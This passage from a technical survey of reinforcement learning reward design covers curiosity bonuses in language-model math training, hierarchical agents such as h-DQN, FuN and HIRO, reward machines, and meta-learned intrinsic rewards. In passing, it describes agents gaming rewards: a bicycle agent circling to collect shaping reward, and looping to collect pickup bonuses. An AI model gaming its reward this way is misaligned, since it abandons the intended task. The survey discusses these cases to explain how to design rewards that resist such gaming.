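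Even with this restriction, adding the bonus directly to the task reward slightly lowered mathematics scores on all three models tested. It also pushed scores for general knowledge, logic and instruction following below the original model's. The drops were modest, but the reward for correct mathematics could not detect or repair them.

Punjwani and Goldblum therefore gave the bonus to a separate copy of the model, the explorer. They kept the shortest correct solution it found for each problem, up to 500 solutions in all, and trained a fresh copy, the student, to imitate them. The student was then rewarded only for correctness. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved in one attempt, over five sets of mathematics problems. All the reinforcement learning runs had 300 training steps except the longer one, which had 1,200.

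| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 61.1 | 28.0 |
| Correctness only | 45.6 | 62.6 | 29.6 |
| Correctness only, four times as long | 47.3 | 63.6 | 30.9 |
| Bonus added directly | 45.1 | 62.2 | 29.2 |
| Explorer and student, one round | 48.9 | 64.7 | 32.2 |
| Explorers and students, several rounds | 51.8 | 66.5 | 34.8 |

One round with an explorer beat ordinary training that was four times as long. This improvement required the filter, so the bonus alone cannot explain it. On the 2024 AIME, the smallest model scored 52.8% with the full method, 50.1% with ordinary training, and 49.8% when the student imitated unfiltered solutions.

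These results seem to conflict with the gain that Dai and colleagues got from adding a bonus directly. The two studies used different bonuses and starting models. Dai and colleagues also reduced the weight of their bonus during training, while Punjwani and Goldblum kept theirs fixed in their direct test. When Dai and colleagues kept the weight fixed, their average gain disappeared, leaving the score at 48.2%.

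The gains lasted after the bonus was gone, at least to the end of training. The best schedule that Dai and colleagues tried kept the bonus strong early and then removed it abruptly. Punjwani and Goldblum's student models never received the bonus. The models in all these training runs had at most about 7 billion parameters, so it is still unclear whether the benefit lasts in much larger models or much longer training.

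Novelty is riskier when a learned model, rather than a reliable checker, scores the answers, because the model's scores are least trustworthy on unfamiliar answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) therefore reverses RND, penalizing answers with high prediction error when choosing the best of several.

### Bonuses that fade and bonuses that stay

A bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{N}$ falls to 1% of its first value after 10,000 visits. As it fades, the task reward again determines which behaviour is best, although the agent may still keep a habit it learned earlier. A bonus that doesn't fade continues to compete with the task reward, so an agent that can earn it forever by watching static may never go to the goal, just as the bicycle agent rode in circles to collect its shaping reward. Converting the bonus to potential form is another way to keep the best policy unchanged.

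Fading a bonus too early also hurts performance. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, a bonus that declined steadily from the start added only 0.5 points to the average score, compared with 2.4 for the one that stayed strong and then stopped. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that in long Atari runs, a bonus may collapse while much of the game is still unexplored, leaving the agent with no good way to continue.

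The bonus that Tuyls and colleagues used compares each solution only with others from the same batch, so it does not fade in this way. A model that has found one reliable method can still get more reward by varying it. This variation is a distraction if users want a single answer, but it is useful if they can check hundreds of attempts and need only one to be right.

A permanent bonus can also make up for a permanent weakness, as the reward for neglected actions did for the bird with no memory.

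## Hierarchies of neural networks and learned subgoals, 2016 to 2026

A subtask reward gives one part of an agent a specific subgoal, unlike a novelty bonus, which rewards the whole agent for finding anything unfamiliar. In the 1990s, programmers usually had to supply the subgoals, and each one needed its own table of values. Neural networks removed the need for separate tables because a network can take the subgoal as an input alongside the state. A single network can therefore learn to reach thousands of subgoals, and practice on one helps with similar ones. Researchers still had to decide where the subgoals should come from.

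### One level chooses and the other acts

Most of the newer agents have two levels, which work in a repeating cycle:

1. The upper level observes the state $s_t$ and picks a subgoal $g$.
2. For the next $k$ steps, the lower level observes both the state and $g$, and chooses ordinary actions. It earns a subtask reward for approaching or reaching $g$.
3. The upper level receives the total task reward from those $k$ steps and picks another subgoal.

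If the upper level chooses from a short list of subgoals, it can learn with much the same Q-learning update as an agent that chooses among options. When it chooses a subgoal every $k = 10$ steps, an episode of 500 steps contains only 50 upper-level decisions, so value updates have to pass reward information back through far fewer decisions.

In *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues built an agent of this kind, h-DQN, and tried it on the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb down ladders and avoid a skull to fetch a key, worth 100 points, then open a door, worth another 300. A standard deep Q-learning agent scored 0 in this game, and the best earlier system they cite averaged 4.16.

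In h-DQN, each subgoal was to reach an object on the screen, such as a ladder, key or door. The lower level received a reward when the player's character reached the object, and it kept the same subgoal until then or until the episode ended. Kulkarni and colleagues first trained the lower level on randomly chosen objects for about 2.3 million steps, then trained both levels together. After another 2 million steps, the agent regularly fetched the key and opened the door, scoring about 400 points per episode.

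The programmers had to build a custom object detector to list the candidate subgoals. The agent learned which object to visit next, but the programmers had already specified that objects were worth visiting.

A smaller test needed no detector. The agent started in the second of six states in a row, and the episode ended when it reached the left end. It earned a reward of 1 if it had visited the right end first, and 0.01 otherwise. Every attempt to move right had a 50% chance of moving it left instead. Ordinary Q-learning converged to a reward of 0.01, while the two-level agent, which could choose any state as a subgoal, averaged about 0.13. An agent that always tries to move right reaches the right end before the left in one episode out of five, so the best possible average is about 0.21.

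### Directions and distances as subgoals

Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent invent its own subgoals. Their agent, FuN, turns each screen into a list of numbers $s_t$, which is a point in a learned space. The upper level, called the Manager, outputs a direction $g_t$ in that space. The lower level, the Worker, earns a reward for moving that way:

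$$r^{\text{int}}_t = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \cos\big(s_t - s_{t-i},\; g_{t-i}\big)$$

The cosine is 1 if the state changes in the Manager's direction, 0 if it changes at a right angle to it, and −1 if it changes in the opposite direction. At every step the Manager sets a new direction for the next $c = 10$ steps, so the reward averages the cosine over the last ten directions.

The algorithm trains the Manager by comparing each direction it sets with the way the agent actually moves over the next ten steps. If the return is better than expected, the algorithm shifts the Manager's direction towards that movement, and if the return is worse, away from it. The Manager can therefore learn which way the agent should go without learning which actions take it there.

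Dayan and Hinton had hidden the task reward from the lower levels of their feudal agent. Vezhnevets and colleagues instead gave the Worker a weighted sum of the task reward and the direction reward, and a version with the direction reward alone did worse.

On Montezuma's Revenge, FuN solved the first room in under 200 million steps and later scored up to 2,600 points. A single-level comparison agent needed over 300 million steps to solve the room and stayed at 400 points until about 900 million. These figures are averages over the best five of 100 runs with different settings, so a typical run would have done worse. Two of FuN's learned subgoals in that room were close to the ladder and the key, which Kulkarni and colleagues had chosen as subgoals by hand. An earlier agent with a pseudo-count bonus had progressed faster than FuN, reaching 6,600 points within 100 million frames. On Seaquest,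 Breakout and Alien, a single-level agent did best.

FuN agents also benefited from earlier training after a change in how often they chose actions. Atari agents usually repeat each chosen action for four frames. Vezhnevets and colleagues trained a FuN agent this way, adjusted its time settings, and then trained it further without the repeats. It did better than agents that started from scratch on every game they tried, whereas the one-level agent benefited from earlier training only on Ms. Pacman.

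Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the learned space. In their agent, HIRO, a subgoal is a desired change in the robot's own measurements, such as the position of its body and limbs. The lower level's reward is minus the distance that remains:

$$r^{\text{int}}_t = -\,\|s_t + g_t - s_{t+1}\|$$

In HIRO, the upper level sets a new subgoal every ten steps. Suppose a robot is 3 metres along a corridor and the upper level sets a subgoal of +4, meaning 4 metres further on. If the next step takes the robot to 3.5 metres, it is still 3.5 metres from the target, so the lower level gets a reward of −3.5. The subgoal then becomes +3.5 so that it still refers to the same place. HIRO's lower level gets a useful reward from its first step, whereas directions in a learned space mean little until the agent has learned the space.

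The tests used a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. It had to reach the end of a U-shaped corridor (Ant Maze), push a block out of its way (Ant Push), or push a block into a gap and cross on it (Ant Fall). The ant earned the task reward for approaching the target, so the reward was not sparse, but it could encourage the wrong moves. In Ant Push, an ant that heads straight for the target pushes the block into its own path.

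The best policies HIRO learned within 10 million steps succeeded 99% of the time in Ant Maze, 92% in Ant Push and 66% in Ant Fall. A single-level agent made almost no progress, and an agent with a curiosity bonus succeeded at most 2% of the time. An imitation of FuN scored zero on all three tasks, but this is weak evidence about the original FuN, which was designed for screen images. FuN's code was not available, so Nachum and colleagues built the imitation from HIRO's code.

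| | h-DQN | FuN | HIRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal | An object on the screen | A direction in a learned space | A change in measured positions |
| When it changes | When the agent reaches it or the episode ends | Every step | Every ten steps |
| Lower level's reward | For reaching the object | For moving in the direction, plus the task reward | Minus the remaining distance |
| Upper level's reward | Task reward | Task reward | Task reward |

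### When the lower level changes

HIRO needs less experience because it stores what it collects and learns from it many times, but the upper level's stored records can become outdated. Suppose that early in training the upper level sets the subgoal "4 metres forward", but the lower level cannot walk yet and the ant stumbles 1 metre to the left. If this happens to bring a good task reward, the stored record links that reward to "4 metres forward". Once the lower level learns to walk, the same subgoal does move the ant 4 metres forward, so the old record no longer reflects what the subgoal does.

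Nachum and colleagues fix such records by changing the subgoal in them. They look for the subgoal $\tilde g$ that would make the current lower level act most like the old one did, which means minimizing

$$\sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1} \|a_i - \mu(s_i, \tilde g_i)\|^2$$

Here $a_i$ are the recorded actions, $\mu$ is the current lower-level policy, and $\tilde g_i$ is the subgoal after the usual adjustment for movement. The algorithm compares ten candidates: the original subgoal, the change that took place, and eight random variations on that change. In the example, it would probably replace "4 metres forward" with a subgoal close to "1 metre left".

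Without this correction, HIRO still did well on the easier tasks but clearly worse on Ant Push and Ant Fall. The researchers also tried training the lower level for 2 million steps and then freezing it to prevent the problem. This gave the best results on a simple apple-gathering task but hurt performance on the harder tasks, where the ant needed to learn new movements in places it had not yet reached.

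A simpler correction relabels each record with the state the robot reached. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) found that both kinds of relabelling sped up learning in an ant maze and that HIRO's worked better.

### Options from the task reward alone

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey by Martin Klissarov and colleagues, notes that in much of the work on learning options, researchers look for intrinsic rewards and then use them to train the options' policies. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) showed how to learn options without such rewards. The designer chooses only the number of options, and the algorithm adjusts their policies and stopping rules to increase the task return.

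For the policies, the algorithm raises the probability of actions that lead to a high task return, taking into account what the agent will do after the option stops. For the stopping rules, it compares the value of continuing the current option, $Q(s,o)$, with the value of choosing afresh, $V(s)$. If $\beta_o(s)$ is the probability that option $o$ stops in state $s$, and $\vartheta$ are the parameters that set it, the update is

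$$\vartheta \leftarrow \vartheta - \eta\,\nabla_\vartheta \beta_o(s)\,\big[Q(s,o) - V(s)\big]$$

If continuing is worth 0.5 and choosing afresh is worth 0.6, the bracket is −0.1 and the option becomes more likely to stop there.

Bacon and colleagues tested this in the grid of four rooms from the original work on options. The agent learned its first goal about as fast as agents without options did. After 1,000 episodes the researchers moved the goal, and the agent with options recovered faster than the others. Its options tended to stop near the doorways, even though nobody had marked the doorways as subgoals.

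But options trained this way often degenerate. Vezhnevets and colleagues describe two common outcomes, where one option does the whole task or the agent switches options at every step. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) explains that single actions are enough to solve any task optimally, so the task reward gives the agent no reason to keep longer behaviours. The stopping rule makes this worse. If the upper level always picks the best option, choosing again is worth at least as much as continuing, so the update can never make an option less likely to stop.

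A common remedy is a "deliberation cost", which requires a new option to beat the current one by a set margin before replacing it. This amounts to an auxiliary reward for keeping the current option, so the method is no longer free of extra signals. Nachum and colleagues could not get any version of option-critic to work on the ant tasks. They suspect that the task reward alone was not enough to teach the options to walk.

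### Writing the stages as a machine

Learned subgoals are useful when the designer does not know the stages of a task. A designer who does know them can write them down compactly as a *reward machine*, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018. A reward machine is a small automaton that runs alongside the environment. Certain events move it from one state to another, and each transition has a reward. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes each state as encoding how far the agent has advanced towards the goal.

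The machine for DoorKey needs three transitions:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | Agent picks up the key | Has key | 0 |
| Has key | Agent opens the door | Door open | 0 |
| Door open | Agent reaches the green square | Finished | 1 |

On any other step, the machine stays in its current state and gives 0. These rewards are exactly the sparse task reward. A designer who wants to reward progress can change the first two zeros to 0.1. The machine has no transition back to "No key", so an agent that keeps picking up and dropping the key collects the pickup bonus only once.

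The machine's state would then be wrong after the agent dropped the key. Adding a transition back to "No key" corrects this, but it again lets the agent gain reward by repeating the loop, unless the designer computes the bonuses from a potential. The potential could be 0, 0.1 and 0.2 for the first three machine states and 0 for "Finished".

Reward machines can also describe tasks in which the reward depends on past events. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of delivering mail to an office. Walking into the office should earn a reward only if the agent has already collected the mail. If the agent cannot observe whether it has the mail, the same step sometimes earns a reward and sometimes does not. Adding the reward machine's state to the observation removes the ambiguity, and ordinary Q-learning then works.

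Because the learning algorithm has access to the reward machine, it can also use each step to update values for machine states the agent wasn't in. Suppose the agent enters the office without the mail and earns nothing. The algorithm can work out from the machine that the same step would have earned a reward in the "has mail" state, and can update the value for that state too. The agent therefore starts learning to deliver mail before it has ever collected any. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes two versions of this method. QRM learns separate values for each machine state, while CRM learns a single function that takes the machine state as an input. The two behave identically when the values are stored in tables, and CRM did slightly better with neural networks.

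This trick would help much less in DoorKey than in the mail task, where the floor is the same whether or not the agent has the mail. In DoorKey, the shut door blocks the way, so the agent can learn little about what it could do with the door open from steps it takes before then.

*Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) describes a hierarchical alternative, in which an upper level picks the next machine state and a lower level learns to reach it. As with MAXQ's subtasks, each behaviour may take the shortest route to its own event even if this makes the next stage longer.

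Someone still has to write the reward machine and supply detectors for its events. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses a large pretrained model to write the machine from a description of the task in words and images. It also attaches a written instruction to each machine state, so that a policy can reuse what it learns in one stage in similar stages.

### Why hierarchy helps

Hierarchical agents could solve tasks that one-level agents could not, for several possible reasons. The upper level makes fewer decisions, so reward propagates back to earlier decisions faster. Its choices, such as "go there", may be easier to evaluate than joint movements. Choosing subgoals at random also takes the agent much further than moving its joints at random. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) separated these explanations in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, using HIRO and four ant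 tasks, two of which required the ant to push a small block to a target. They ran each agent five times for 10 million steps.

HIRO normally sets a new subgoal every ten steps, and its upper level learns from records that are also ten steps long. Nachum and colleagues varied the two numbers independently. In Ant Maze and Ant Push, the agent did much worse when the upper level learned from one-step records, but any longer record was enough. Holding subgoals for longer while exploring helped in three of the four tasks. But even an agent that changed its subgoal at every step made some progress, so neither number could explain the whole advantage.

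They then trained an ordinary one-level agent on data that came 30% from HIRO and 70% from its own attempts, with task rewards summed over three steps. This "shadow" agent did about as well as HIRO on every task except Ant Maze, where it was slightly worse. Without HIRO's data, the same kind of agent had made almost no progress, with or without the summed rewards. A one-level policy could therefore represent and learn the solution, and had failed earlier because it lacked good experience.

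The last test replaced the hierarchy altogether with two simpler ways to explore:

- *Explore & Exploit* trained one agent on the task reward and another on reaching random places. Every few steps, the algorithm picked which agent would act next, choosing the explorer 20% of the time.
- *Switching Ensemble* trained five agents on the task reward and picked one at random every few steps.

Explore & Exploit matched HIRO on every task except the maze with a block, and Switching Ensemble matched HIRO on every task except Ant Push. Both usually did better when the same agent stayed in control for several steps.

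Nachum and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of hierarchy came from better exploration, though they do not quantify it. Most of the rest came from summing rewards over several steps, which a one-level agent can also do. They note that a 2008 study by Jong, Hester and Stone also found exploration to be a key benefit of options. The result covers only agents with a fixed time between subgoals, and they did not test whether a hierarchy helps when the agent moves to a new task. *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which used a different method, also found that hierarchy generally helped, but less clearly as the number of levels grew.

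The shadow agent suggests that subgoals can speed up learning without constraining the final behaviour. It never received a subtask reward, so it did not have to pass through the subgoals. The student models that learned from a curiosity-driven explorer's solutions in mathematics had the same advantage.

### Subtasks that keep the task reward

Options are useful for planning as well as exploration. An agent with a model of its environment can use them to plan many steps at a time, but then it matters whether each option is part of a good plan. An option trained only to reach a doorway will take the shortest path, even if a longer one would earn more task reward.

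Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose that a subtask should keep the task reward and add a bonus for where it stops. The option that solves it maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{K}\gamma^{\,j-1} r_j + \gamma^{K-1} z(s_K)\Big]$$

where $r_j$ is the task reward on step $j$ and $K$ is the step on which the option stops. The stopping value $z(s)$ is the agent's current estimate of the state's value for the main task, except that it is set optimistically high in the doorway. Without that exception, the subtask would just be the main task again.

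In one example, a grid has two rooms joined by a doorway, with a reward of 1 at the goal. Between the start and the doorway is an area where each step gives −1. The ordinary subtask produces an option that takes the shortest path, straight through this area, while the reward-respecting subtask produces one that goes around it. Planning with the reward-respecting option was much faster than planning with single actions. Planning with the shortest-path option was slower than planning with no option, because the planner had to consider it in every state and it was rarely part of a good route.

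A large stopping bonus can lead an option to accept penalties in order to stop sooner. With a stopping value of 1, each step of delay lowers the return by about 0.01, so a detour around the penalties loses little. With a value of 100, each step of delay lowers it by about 1, as much as a step through the penalty area, and the learned option went straight through. Even so, planning with a value of 10 remained fast.

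In a larger grid with four rooms and unreliable moves, planning was fastest with reward-respecting options, followed by shortest-path options. Option-critic's options came last, although they were also trained on the task reward. They worked well only along the routes the agent usually took and were nearly random elsewhere. Planning with single actions alone was slow at first but ended slightly ahead of the others. These comparisons count planning operations but not the experience needed to learn the options and their models.

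Keeping the task reward also makes the option less flexible. If the penalty area moves, the agent has to relearn the reward-respecting option, while the shortest path to the doorway stays the same. The method suits environments where the penalties for moving around are stable but the most valuable destination keeps changing.

Sutton and colleagues see these subtasks as one stage of a larger design called Oak, short for "Options and Knowledge". An Oak agent would find useful features of its world, set itself a subtask for each, learn an option for each subtask and a model of what the option does, and plan with the models. It would then choose which features to keep based partly on how useful the plans were. In the experiments, people chose the features and the stages ran one after another, whereas the full design would run all the stages at once.

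In 2026 Sutton and Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab, a company in Toronto (The Decoder, *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*). They aim to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses (The Next Web, *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*). The founders argue that the world is too large for any model to learn everything in advance (BetaKit, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*). If so, an agent would need to keep setting itself new subtasks, since no designer could list them beforehand.

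### Behaviours inside a sequence model

An agent can also learn subgoals from the behaviour of others. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) started with a sequence model, a network trained, like a language model, to predict the next item in a sequence. Theirs predicted the next action in recordings of expert agents that visited coloured places in a certain order. The task had two versions, one on a grid and one with the simulated ant. The recordings contained no rewards or subgoal labels.

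The researchers could read the current subgoal from the model's internal activity, even though the model had only ever predicted one action at a time. They could also control the subgoal with a small change to the activity halfway through the network, which made the model head for a chosen colour.

They then froze the model and trained a second network, the metacontroller, to find such changes without labels. At each step, it could keep its current change or switch to a new one. They trained it to help predict the experts' actions while passing as little information as possible to the model. The metacontroller learned to switch almost exactly when the expert moved on to a new subgoal, so each change, together with its learned moment of switching, worked like an option.

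In the last stage, which Kobayashi and colleagues call internal RL, a new policy learned to choose among these changes and held each one until the metacontroller signalled a switch. The tasks had longer sequences of colours, in orders absent from the recordings. The only reward was 1 for completing the whole sequence.

Ordinary GRPO training, starting from the same sequence model, failed. When the model chose actions one at a time, it completed a new task about once in a million attempts, so GRPO had almost nothing to learn from. Internal RL reached a high success rate within a million episodes, while every alternative the researchers tried failed to learn. One alternative, which picked a new internal change at every step, also started with a comparatively high success rate but did not improve. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the difference to credit assignment, because holding each change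 for many steps leaves far fewer decisions to share the credit for a success.

Freezing the sequence model was also essential. When the researchers trained it together with the metacontroller, the metacontroller usually switched once at the start and never again, much as a single option comes to dominate in option-critic.

This method needs no subtask reward, because the agent learns behaviours by imitation and then uses the task reward to learn which ones to choose. The final training stage changes only which behaviours the agent uses and in what order, so the agent would have no direct way to learn a movement at that stage if none of the experts had made it. Kobayashi and colleagues warn that their tasks were simple and deliberately built from subgoals, and they suggest trying the method on reasoning in language models.

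## Learning the reward by gradient through the agent's own training, 2018 to 2026

Dabney and Barto had improved a reward by differentiating through every learning update of an agent's life, but only in small grid worlds. From 2018, researchers did something similar with two neural networks, one for the agent's policy and one for its reward. An inner loop trains the policy on the learned reward, and an outer loop adjusts the reward network to raise the task return. This approach to the optimal reward problem scales better.

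### Differentiating through one update

Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the policy and $\eta$ those of the learned reward. The agent trains to increase $J_\eta(\theta)$, its expected return from the learned reward, while the designer cares about $J(\theta)$, its expected task return. The inner update, with step size $\alpha$, is

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta J_\eta(\theta)$$

The new parameters $\theta'$ depend on $\eta$, because a slightly different reward would have led to a slightly different update. The chain rule gives the effect of such a change on the task return:

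$$\nabla_\eta J(\theta') = \Big(\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \eta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\theta'} J(\theta')$$

This derivative is the *meta-gradient*, and the outer update moves $\eta$ a small step along it. The right-hand factor is the ordinary policy gradient for the task reward. The left-hand factor measures how the policy update changes with the learned reward. If making an action more likely would increase the task return, the outer loop raises the learned reward for that action.

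Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, with task rewards of 1 and 0. It takes the first with probability $\sigma(\theta) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which is 0.5 when $\theta = 0$. The learned reward is $\eta$ for the first action and 0 for the second, and $\eta$ starts at 0. The expected learned reward is therefore $\eta\,\sigma(\theta)$. The slope of $\sigma$ at 0 is 0.25, so an inner update with a step size of 1 gives

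$$\theta' = 0 + 0.25\,\eta$$

With $\eta = 0$ the inner update leaves the policy unchanged, but $\theta'$ would rise by 0.25 for each unit of $\eta$. The task return after the update is $\sigma(\theta')$, whose slope with respect to $\theta'$ is also 0.25. The meta-gradient is $0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.0625$, and an outer step of size 4 sets $\eta$ to 0.25. The next inner update moves $\theta$ to 0.0625, which raises the probability of the better action from 0.500 to about 0.516.

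One update on the task reward itself would have raised it to 0.562. A problem this simple doesn't need a learned reward. A learned reward can help when the task reward arrives late, because the reward network can give a reward on every step, or when later agents can reuse it.

### Learning a bonus within one life

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, used this method to learn a bonus while the agent learned its task. The agent trained on the task reward plus a weighted learned reward, and the outer loop adjusted the learned reward to increase the task return alone. Scoring the updated policy properly would take a new episode, so to save experience the algorithm reused the old one and corrected for the change in how likely the policy was to take each action.

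The researchers tested the learned bonus on 15 Atari games for 50 million steps each. It improved the average score on all 15. On a scale based on human scores, the gains ranged from 2% on Double Dunk to 189% on Up 'n Down, and nine games improved by more than 10%. The comparison gave the learned bonus an advantage, because the researchers tried several settings of it for each game and reported the best, while the ordinary agent kept its default settings. A constant bonus for staying alive did better than the learned one on Space Invaders and Asterix.

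Zheng and colleagues chose 15 games in which the ordinary agent already did well but could learn faster. None were among the seven that researchers had classed as hardest to explore. As Dabney and Barto had found, the outer loop has nothing to learn from if the agent never earns any task reward.

The method can also help when rewards are delayed. In a second test, five simulated robots received their accumulated task reward once every 20 steps. Adding the learned reward clearly improved the performance of four robots but worsened that of the fifth, the four-legged ant. The researchers then removed the task reward from the agent's training and left only the learned reward. Three robots did about as well as with both rewards, one did worse and one did better. The learned reward therefore contained enough information about the task to train a policy alone.

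### A reward that lasts for many lives

The 2018 algorithm learned its reward for one agent on one task and scored it by the return of single episodes. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) trained one reward function over many lives. Each life begins with a random policy and a new task, and lasts for many episodes. Only the reward function carries over between lives. The agent trains on the learned reward alone, while the outer loop adjusts the reward function to increase the lifetime return.

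The reward function is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. Its input is the agent's whole history, including past states, actions, task rewards and the ends of episodes. It can therefore reward the agent for going to a place the first time and stop doing so later. Earlier episodes affect the agent's policy only through changes in its weights.

The outer gradient follows the same chain rule, with the lifetime return $G^{\text{life}}_t$ from step $t$ onwards:

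$$\nabla_\eta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial \theta_t}{\partial \eta}\Big)^{\!\top} g_t\, G^{\text{life}}_t\Big]$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the agent's action at step $t$, as in the ordinary policy gradient. The factor $\partial\theta_t/\partial\eta$ depends on every policy update so far, and a life can contain thousands of updates. Zheng and colleagues traced the factor back through only five updates. They also trained a second recurrent network to predict how much task reward the agent would collect in the rest of its life, which let them update the learned reward before the life ended.

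They tested the method in four grid worlds:

| Grid world | Task reward | What changes | One life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | Positive at one invisible goal | The goal's position, each life | 200 episodes of up to 100 steps |
| Random ABC | A: −1 to 1; B: −0.5 to 0; C: 0 to 0.5 | The values, each life | 50 episodes of up to 10 steps |
| Key-Box | The same values, in boxes that need a key | The values, each life; all positions, each episode | 5,000 episodes of up to 100 steps |
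| Non-stationary ABC | A: 1; B: −0.5; C: −1 | A and C swap values every 250 episodes | 1,000 episodes of up to 10 steps |

In Empty Rooms, the learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to go straight back there. Agents learned faster with this reward than with the task reward or a count-based novelty bonus. The count-based bonus and the ICM bonus, which rewards prediction errors, kept drawing the agent to other places after it had found the goal.

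In Random ABC, an agent that always goes to C earns 0.25 per episode on average. An agent that tries A and C once each, then keeps to the better one, earns about 0.40 per episode from then on. Over 50 episodes, the first agent's total is 12.5 and the second's is about 19. The first visit to A earns 0 on average, so an outer loop that scored single episodes would discourage it, but one that scores the agent's whole life can encourage it. The learned reward led agents to try A, then C, then the better of the two, and their results were close to those of a hand-designed strategy.

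Key-Box is much like DoorKey, but its random positions give more than 3 billion possible states. Agents trained on the task reward never learned to open a box, while agents with the learned reward explored almost optimally. One difficulty with the task reward is that a randomly chosen box is worth 0 on average, so early successes may give an agent little reason to go back for the key.

The values in Non-stationary ABC swap at regular intervals, and the reward network learned the timing. A few episodes before each swap, it began to give negative rewards for the agent's current behavior. The agent's choices became more random, and the agent adapted quickly once the values changed.

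Zheng and colleagues also tried a reward network that saw only the current step. It did much worse, since a single step doesn't show where the agent has been or what values it has found. Replacing the lifetime return with the episode return hurt performance in every world except Empty Rooms, where finding the goal is rewarded within the same episode.

The learned reward had an advantage over the task reward and the novelty bonuses because, unlike them, it carried knowledge from earlier lives. For Random ABC, acquiring that knowledge took about 256 million steps. The outer loop made 200,000 updates, each based on 64 parallel lives with five runs of four steps. The agents that use the resulting reward live for at most 500 steps. As with the hand-searched rewards for the Boxes grid, so much computation makes sense only if many agents use the result.

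### Passing on a reward or a policy

A policy can also carry useful knowledge from earlier lives into later ones. Zheng and colleagues compared their learned reward with two methods that take this approach. RL² trains a recurrent policy that adapts to a new task by using its memory of what has happened so far in its life. MAML learns starting weights from which a policy can adapt in a few updates.

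When nothing about the agent changed, RL² did best. RL² and MAML performed well from the first episodes because they started with policies that could already move around the grid. An agent with the learned reward started from random behaviour, but it later overtook MAML and approached the final performance of RL².

The researchers then made three changes in Random ABC. They reversed the controls, so that left became right and up became down. They gave the agent four extra actions for diagonal moves. They also trained agents with Q-learning instead of the actor-critic method used during the search for the reward.

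| Change | Learned reward | RL² and MAML |
|---|---|---|
| None | Slow start, strong finish | Strong start; RL² best overall |
| Reversed controls | Still useful | Poor |
| Four extra actions | Still useful | Not applicable to the new actions |
| Q-learning instead of actor-critic | Still useful | Not applicable |

When an agent's controls are reversed, a policy trained with the old ones moves it the wrong way. The learned reward remains correct because it depends on where the agent goes, not which button takes it there. A new agent has to learn the controls from scratch anyway, so reversing them does not put it at a disadvantage. Zheng and colleagues distinguish between knowing "what to do" and "how to do" it. Knowledge in a reward affects behaviour only after an agent has spent time learning from it, but other agents can use it too. A designer who will train the same kind of agent again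 should therefore pass on the policy, while one who expects the agent's body or learning algorithm to change has good reason to pass on the reward.

This is the clearest evidence so far that a reward can carry over to a different agent, the third sense of flexibility. But the new agents had the same grid, objects and range of rewards as the old ones. The learned reward for Empty Rooms discourages exploration after the first goal, because no life in training had two goals. In a world with a second, better goal, this reward would probably keep the agent from finding it. The agent trains only on the learned reward, so no separate task reward can correct the mistake.

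### Learned weights for hand-made rewards

A designer often has some idea of what counts as progress but doubts whether the numbers are right. In *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020) keep the designer's shaping reward $f$ and learn only how much to trust it:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + z_\phi(s,a)\,f(s,a)$$

The weight $z_\phi$ is a network with parameters $\phi$. The inner loop trains the policy on $\tilde r$, and the outer loop adjusts $\phi$ to increase the task return. A weight of 0 removes the designer's reward in that state, and a negative weight reverses it.

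The first test was balancing a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps. The task reward was −1 for letting the pole fall, and the shaping reward was 0.1 for pushing in the direction that straightens the pole. With discrete actions, PPO, a common policy gradient method, reached about 170 steps without shaping and almost 200 with it. Because the shaping reward helped, the outer loop raised its weight, from 1 to as much as 1.8 in the version with continuous actions.

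Hu and colleagues then reversed the shaping reward, so that the agent lost 0.1 whenever it straightened the pole. Agents that simply added this reward did badly throughout. The outer loop learned negative weights, which made the harmful reward helpful again. In the discrete version, two of the three variants did better than PPO without shaping. New agents that started with the learned weights learned faster than the agents that had produced them.

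The three variants did less well when the shaping rewards were drawn at random between −1 and 1. They reached only about 150 steps in the discrete version, compared with 170 for PPO without shaping. An agent needs experience to learn to ignore a useless shaping reward, and until it does, the reward can mislead the policy.

The agent learned faster with a single weight for all states than with the network when the hint was entirely good or entirely bad. The network did better when the hint was right for a pole leaning one way and wrong for the other. A designer who suspects only that a bonus is too large may need only a single learned weight.

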